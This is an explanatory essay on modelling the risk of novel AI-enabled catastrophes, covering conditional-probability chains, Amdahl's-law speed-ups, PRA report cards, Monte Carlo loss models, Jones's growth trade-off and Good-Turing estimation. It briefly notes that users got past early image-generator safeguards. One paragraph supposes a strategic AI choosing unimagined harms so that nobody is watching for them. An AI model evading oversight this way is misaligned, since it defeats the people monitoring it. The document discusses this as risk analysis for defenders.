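An expert's probability is a single number, and other people can't see what went into it. A risk model splits the question into parts, so people can disagree about one part at a time. For novel threats the simplest model follows from four hopes that Nielsen lists. People would have to hope that no recipe for ruin exists, that an AI couldn't find one if it did, that safeguards would stop people from learning it, and that nobody who learned it would be willing and able to use it. A catastrophe of this kind happens only if all four hopes fail:

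P(catastrophe) = P(exists) × P(found | exists) × P(escapes | found) × P(used | escapes)

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a recipe exists, a 50 per cent chance that AI finds it within 30 years, a 20 per cent chance that it gets past the safeguards, and a 50 per cent chance that somebody then uses it. Multiplying these gives a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Without AI, the chance that the recipe exists is still 20 per cent, but people might have a 5 per cent chance of finding it in the same period, a 50 per cent chance of letting it spread, and the same 50 per cent chance of using it, which gives 0.25 per cent. AI therefore adds 0.75 percentage points and makes the catastrophe four times as likely.

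If the chance that a recipe exists is 2 per cent instead of 20, AI adds only 0.075 percentage points of risk, but it still multiplies the risk by four. People with different views on whether such recipes exist can therefore agree about the ratio but disagree widely about how much risk AI adds.

### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the estimates is correct only if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. Estimating each step separately treats the steps as independent, which they probably aren't. For example, a short, simple recipe would be easier for an AI to find, to slip past safeguards and to use.

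Suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile or robust. Each of the four steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening in a fragile world and a 10 per cent chance in a robust one. The chance that all four happen is the average of 0.9^4 and 0.1^4, or about 33 per cent. Each step considered by itself has a 50 per cent chance, but multiplying those four probabilities gives only about 6 per cent. This is too low because each step that happens is evidence that the world is fragile, so the conditional probabilities rise along the chain, from 50 per cent to 82, 89 and 90.

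Dependence can also lower the risk. If an alarming discovery led developers to tighten their safeguards, the chance of escape might fall from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, which would reduce the 6 per cent estimate to about 1 per cent. People have also spent centuries finding simple things by tinkering, so any recipes they have missed may be unusually hard to carry out.

The third step is also harder to estimate because there will be many AI systems. Nielsen argues that safeguards would have to work on every superintelligence ever built, and that making a safe system unsafe is far easier than building a safe one. For example, users of the image generator Stable Diffusion quickly found ways around its early restrictions. If 50 systems each have an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing the recipe, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. If all 50 rely on one method that either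 works on all of them or fails on all of them, the chance is still 2 per cent, so assuming independence in that case would overstate the danger.

The chain also omits any harm the recipe could cause without being used. Nielsen expects that if mass destruction became as easy as buying a gun, there would be far more surveillance, unrest and authoritarian government, and he calls that the optimistic case.

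### How much faster discoveries might come

The second step, whether AI finds the recipe, depends on how far thought can replace experiment. Let f be the share of research time that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as waiting for experiments, and suppose that AI makes everything else run a times as fast. The overall speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / a)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Combining it with the earlier base rate of 0.028 new classes of weapon a year gives a rough estimate. The calculation is illustrative and does not come from a published model. It uses a = 10 and assumes that the rate of new classes rises in proportion to the speed-up.

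| Share of time that thought can't shorten (f) | Speed-up | Chance of a new class in ten years | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 24.4 per cent | – |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 26.5 per cent | 2.1 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 39.9 per cent | 15.5 points |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 57.7 per cent | 33.3 points |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 77.1 per cent | 52.7 points |
| 0 | 10 | 93.9 per cent | 69.5 points |

The ten-year chance rises from about 24 per cent to about 40 per cent if half of the time is fixed, and to about 77 per cent if only a tenth is. The decimals make the subtraction work, but the inputs are much less accurate than that. Technologies that need years of laboratory work belong near the top of the table, and those reachable only by reasoning in the strong sense belong near the bottom.

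With f at 0.5, even infinitely fast thinking would raise the ten-year chance only from 40 to 43 per cent. Reducing the number of experiments needed has a larger effect. If AI makes thinking ten times faster and also cuts experimental time by a factor of 2.5, the speed-up becomes 1/(0.5/2.5 + 0.5/10), or 4, and the chance rises to 67 per cent.

If f is 0.5, AI could add about 6 to 21 points, depending on where the base rate falls within its 90 per cent range. Nobody has measured f for weapons research, and it probably differs a lot between software and biology.

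The calculation leaves out several things that matter more than the arithmetic:

- **Defences speed up too.** The table would be the same whether a defence arrived ten years before the weapon or ten years after it.
- **Discovery is not use.** A government might keep a new weapon for decades without using it, and most uses of a new weapon would fall well short of devastating civilization.
- **Some discoveries may be impossible without AI at any speed.** Their rate in the past was zero, and ten times zero is still zero.

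To fix the last omission, we would have to add a separate rate for discoveries that only AI can make. If that rate were 0.01 a year, for example, the 40 per cent would rise to about 46 per cent, with AI responsible for all of the increase. We cannot get that rate from historical records, and the answer depends on it more when the threats are more novel.

### Scoring scenarios

Researchers have published more detailed models, several of which adapt methods from other industries. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. They trace the sequences of failures that could lead to a disaster, such as a pump stopping and its backup failing to start, and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) describe a version for general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They warn that an AI has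 no parts with known failure rates, and that it may fail in ways its designers never considered.

The assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They take each item in turn, suppose that it reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then write a scenario and divide it into steps. A simple case has the same form as Nielsen's chain:

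P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that one step can change the likelihood of the next. Because data are scarce, the assessors choose broad bands instead of exact figures. They use six levels of severity and nine levels of likelihood, with likelihood ranging from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A standard table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card lists the results for each part of the system.

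When several scenarios concern the same part of the system, the report card gives the highest risk level among them, and when assessors still disagree after discussion, they use the highest estimate. This prevents lower ratings from averaging out a serious danger, but the result is not a best guess at the total risk. If a disaster could happen in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the highest single probability is 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one of them happens is nearly 10 per cent. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice this, but the table leaves out any scenarios the assessors didn't write.

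The method can partly allow for threats that nobody has named. Assessors can start with a harm, such as the collapse of the food supply, and work backwards to what would have to go wrong, without specifying the exact weapon. For dangers that nobody has noticed or would understand, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend continued searching and an ample safety margin, whose size is a matter of judgement. They designed the method to cover many dangers roughly rather than a few precisely. In 2025 the spreadsheet that implements it was still an early version in its first user tests.

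### Simulating a known attack

SaferAI, a French non-profit organization, and its colleagues aim for numerical estimates with stated uncertainty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines written scenarios with simulation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, summarizes how the method works:

1. Historical data give the risk without AI.
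2. Experts judge how far an AI's results on particular tests would change each number in the scenario.
3. The modellers turn each expert's estimate of a probability into a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is.
4. A computer picks a value from every curve, works out the result, and repeats this many times. Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo simulation.

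In an invented example, criminals attack a certain kind of company 100 times a year. Two per cent of the attacks succeed, costing $5 million each, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. Experts look at an AI's test scores and judge that it would raise the number of attacks to 150 a year and the success rate to 4 per cent. The expected loss would then be $30 million a year, $20 million of it due to the AI. If the experts think the success rate could be anywhere from 2 to 8 per cent, the simulation produces a range of losses and shows how often each occurred across its runs.

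A simulation can also correct the error that comes from using only the average value of an uncertain input. Suppose that f, the share of research time that thought can't shorten, is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. At the average value, 0.5, the ten-year chance of a new class of weapon was 40 per cent. But the average of the chances for all five values is about 46 per cent, because low values of f raise the risk by more than high values reduce it.

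Modellers have to choose a rule for connecting the steps, as *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) explains, and the results depend on that choice. A simulation will run equally well whether they treat two safeguards as independent or assume that they always fail together. The paper also shows a direct way to estimate additional risk. In its warehouse example, the modeller describes the picking stage once with human workers and once with robots, then compares the results.

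SaferAI's method suits threats with a history. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a set of cyberattack models whose steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques attackers use. A threat that nobody has named has no past losses, no test and no entry in the catalogue. The simulation also covers only uncertainty about the modellers' input numbers, so the estimate needs the same kind of correction for a missing step as for a flawed safety report.

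A detailed scenario doesn't have to produce a number. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) observes that researchers often develop scenarios and calculations separately. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from an AI's capability to the final harm without trying to quantify them. Such a map can show where to intervene even when the probabilities are guesses. But Chin chose six commonly discussed risks, and noted that nobody had yet credibly claimed that AI was suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons.

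### Losses from events nobody has seen

The scenario writers and underwriters that Carpenter and colleagues propose would supply the numbers for a loss model of a kind that insurers use. Total losses over a period are the sum of the losses from each disaster:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of disasters, which occur at random at an average rate λ, and each Z is the damage from one of them. If the average damage is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ.

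An analyst who relies only on history estimates λ, the yearly rate of disasters, by dividing the number of disasters by the number of years, T. If there have been no disasters, the estimate is zero, and so is its variance, which is calculated as λ/T. Taken literally, a hundred years without a disaster would prove that one can never happen. The base rate for new weapons avoided this problem by starting the count at half an event.

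Carpenter and colleagues therefore add the losses from disasters that people have imagined to the losses from those that have happened. Suppose a team has written a scenario with an expected loss of $300 million a year. An analyst who hasn't done this work might allow for only 30 per cent of that loss, and would then underestimate the annual risk by $210 million. Their equation also has a term for disasters that nobody has imagined, but their estimate leaves it out because no person or machine can observe it. They also warn that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident that little is left to imagine.

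The model assumes that one disaster doesn't make another more likely. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a new method of attack might set off a series of attacks. If attacks arrive independently at a rate of one every five years, the chance of two or more in the same year is under 2 per cent. If half of them provoke another within the year, the chance rises to about 10 per cent. Such clusters could be the usual pattern for a novel threat, because everyone who learned the method could use it before any defence existed.

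An AI that chose its actions strategically would be even harder to model. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that it might prefer kinds of harm that people hadn't imagined, since nobody would be watching for them. Publishing every scenario would then show the AI what to avoid, so they suggest keeping some private.

### Setting risk against growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and brings a 1 per cent annual chance of human extinction for as long as people use it. They choose how many years, T, to use it. Growth and risk both stop after that, and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−0.01T).

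How long people should use AI depends on how much they value extra wealth. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If every doubling of consumption brings the same benefit, people should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be about 55 times as high, but there would be a one-in-three chance of human extinction. If the benefit of extra wealth falls off faster, at a rate economists often consider realistic, people should stop after four or five years, with a risk of about 4 per cent.

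Jones's model can include a threat that nobody has named, because it doesn't tie the risk to a particular cause. But it takes the risk as an input and doesn't estimate it, and the answer is very sensitive to that input. Under the assumptions that justified 40 years of AI use, a risk of 1.7 per cent a year would make any use a mistake. An unforeseen danger that added only 0.7 percentage points a year could therefore reverse the decision.

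| Model | Main inputs | Output | Can it include a threat nobody has named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step chain | Four conditional probabilities | Chance of catastrophe | Yes, but nobody can measure the inputs |
| Speed-up calculation | Past rate of new weapons, f and a | Chance of a new class of weapon | Only if people could have found it without AI |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Scenarios and broad bands | Risk levels for parts of an AI system | Partly, through open-ended scenarios or a safety margin |
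| SaferAI and colleagues | Past losses, test scores and expert estimates | Range of losses | No |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Scenarios, with a rate and a cost for each | Expected losses and their spread | Only once somebody has imagined it |
| Jones | Growth, risk and the value of life | How long to use AI | Yes, but somebody else must estimate the risk |

### Estimating the unseen

Statisticians do have a way to estimate how often something entirely new will turn up. Alan Turing devised it while working on German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has seen, which statisticians call the missing mass, is roughly

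missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of events)

Suppose a company has recorded 20 security incidents. Nine involved stolen passwords, five were false invoices and three were lost laptops. The other three were each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next incident will be something new is therefore about 3/20, or 15 per cent.

This works because we can tell from the record how often surprises have happened. If we remove any one of the 20 incidents, we can check whether the other 19 include one of the same kind. For 17 of the incidents, they do. The other three are each the only one of their kind, so each would have surprised someone who knew only about the rest.

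The estimate is rough because there are so few incidents. If only one kind of incident had appeared exactly once, the estimate would have been 5 per cent, and if six kinds had, it would have been 30 per cent. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the incidents into kinds. It gives the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, but doesn't measure how much damage that incident would do.

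The method fails for new classes of weapon. If we count the invention of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as three events, each kind appears once, so the estimated chance that the next class will be new is 3/3. That is true by definition and doesn't indicate when the next class will come. If we instead count every use of these weapons in war, each kind appears more than once, so the estimate is zero.

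A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes the next event comes from the same process as the earlier ones, and a highly capable AI could change that process. Suppose that after the company's 20 incidents, a third of all new ones come from AI systems that always find methods nobody has used before. The chance that the next incident is new is then two thirds of 15 per cent plus one third of 100 per cent, or about 43 per cent. Even careful analysis of a long and well-sorted record could not reveal this change in advance, because the record would be the same whether or not the change was about to happen.

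Attackers may make the problem worse even without AI, because they have a reason to pick methods that defenders haven't seen. People can also mistake a new thing for a familiar one, as Fermi's team did with fission, which makes the missing mass look smaller than it is.

The formula is more useful for detecting a change after it has begun. If 4 of the last 200 software flaws were each the only one of their kind, the missing mass is about 2 per cent. If the next 200, sorted the same way, include 20 such flaws, it has risen to 10 per cent, which would suggest that something is now finding new kinds of flaw. This can work for small, frequent incidents that people survive and record, but it could not warn of a recipe for ruin whose first use was the catastrophe.
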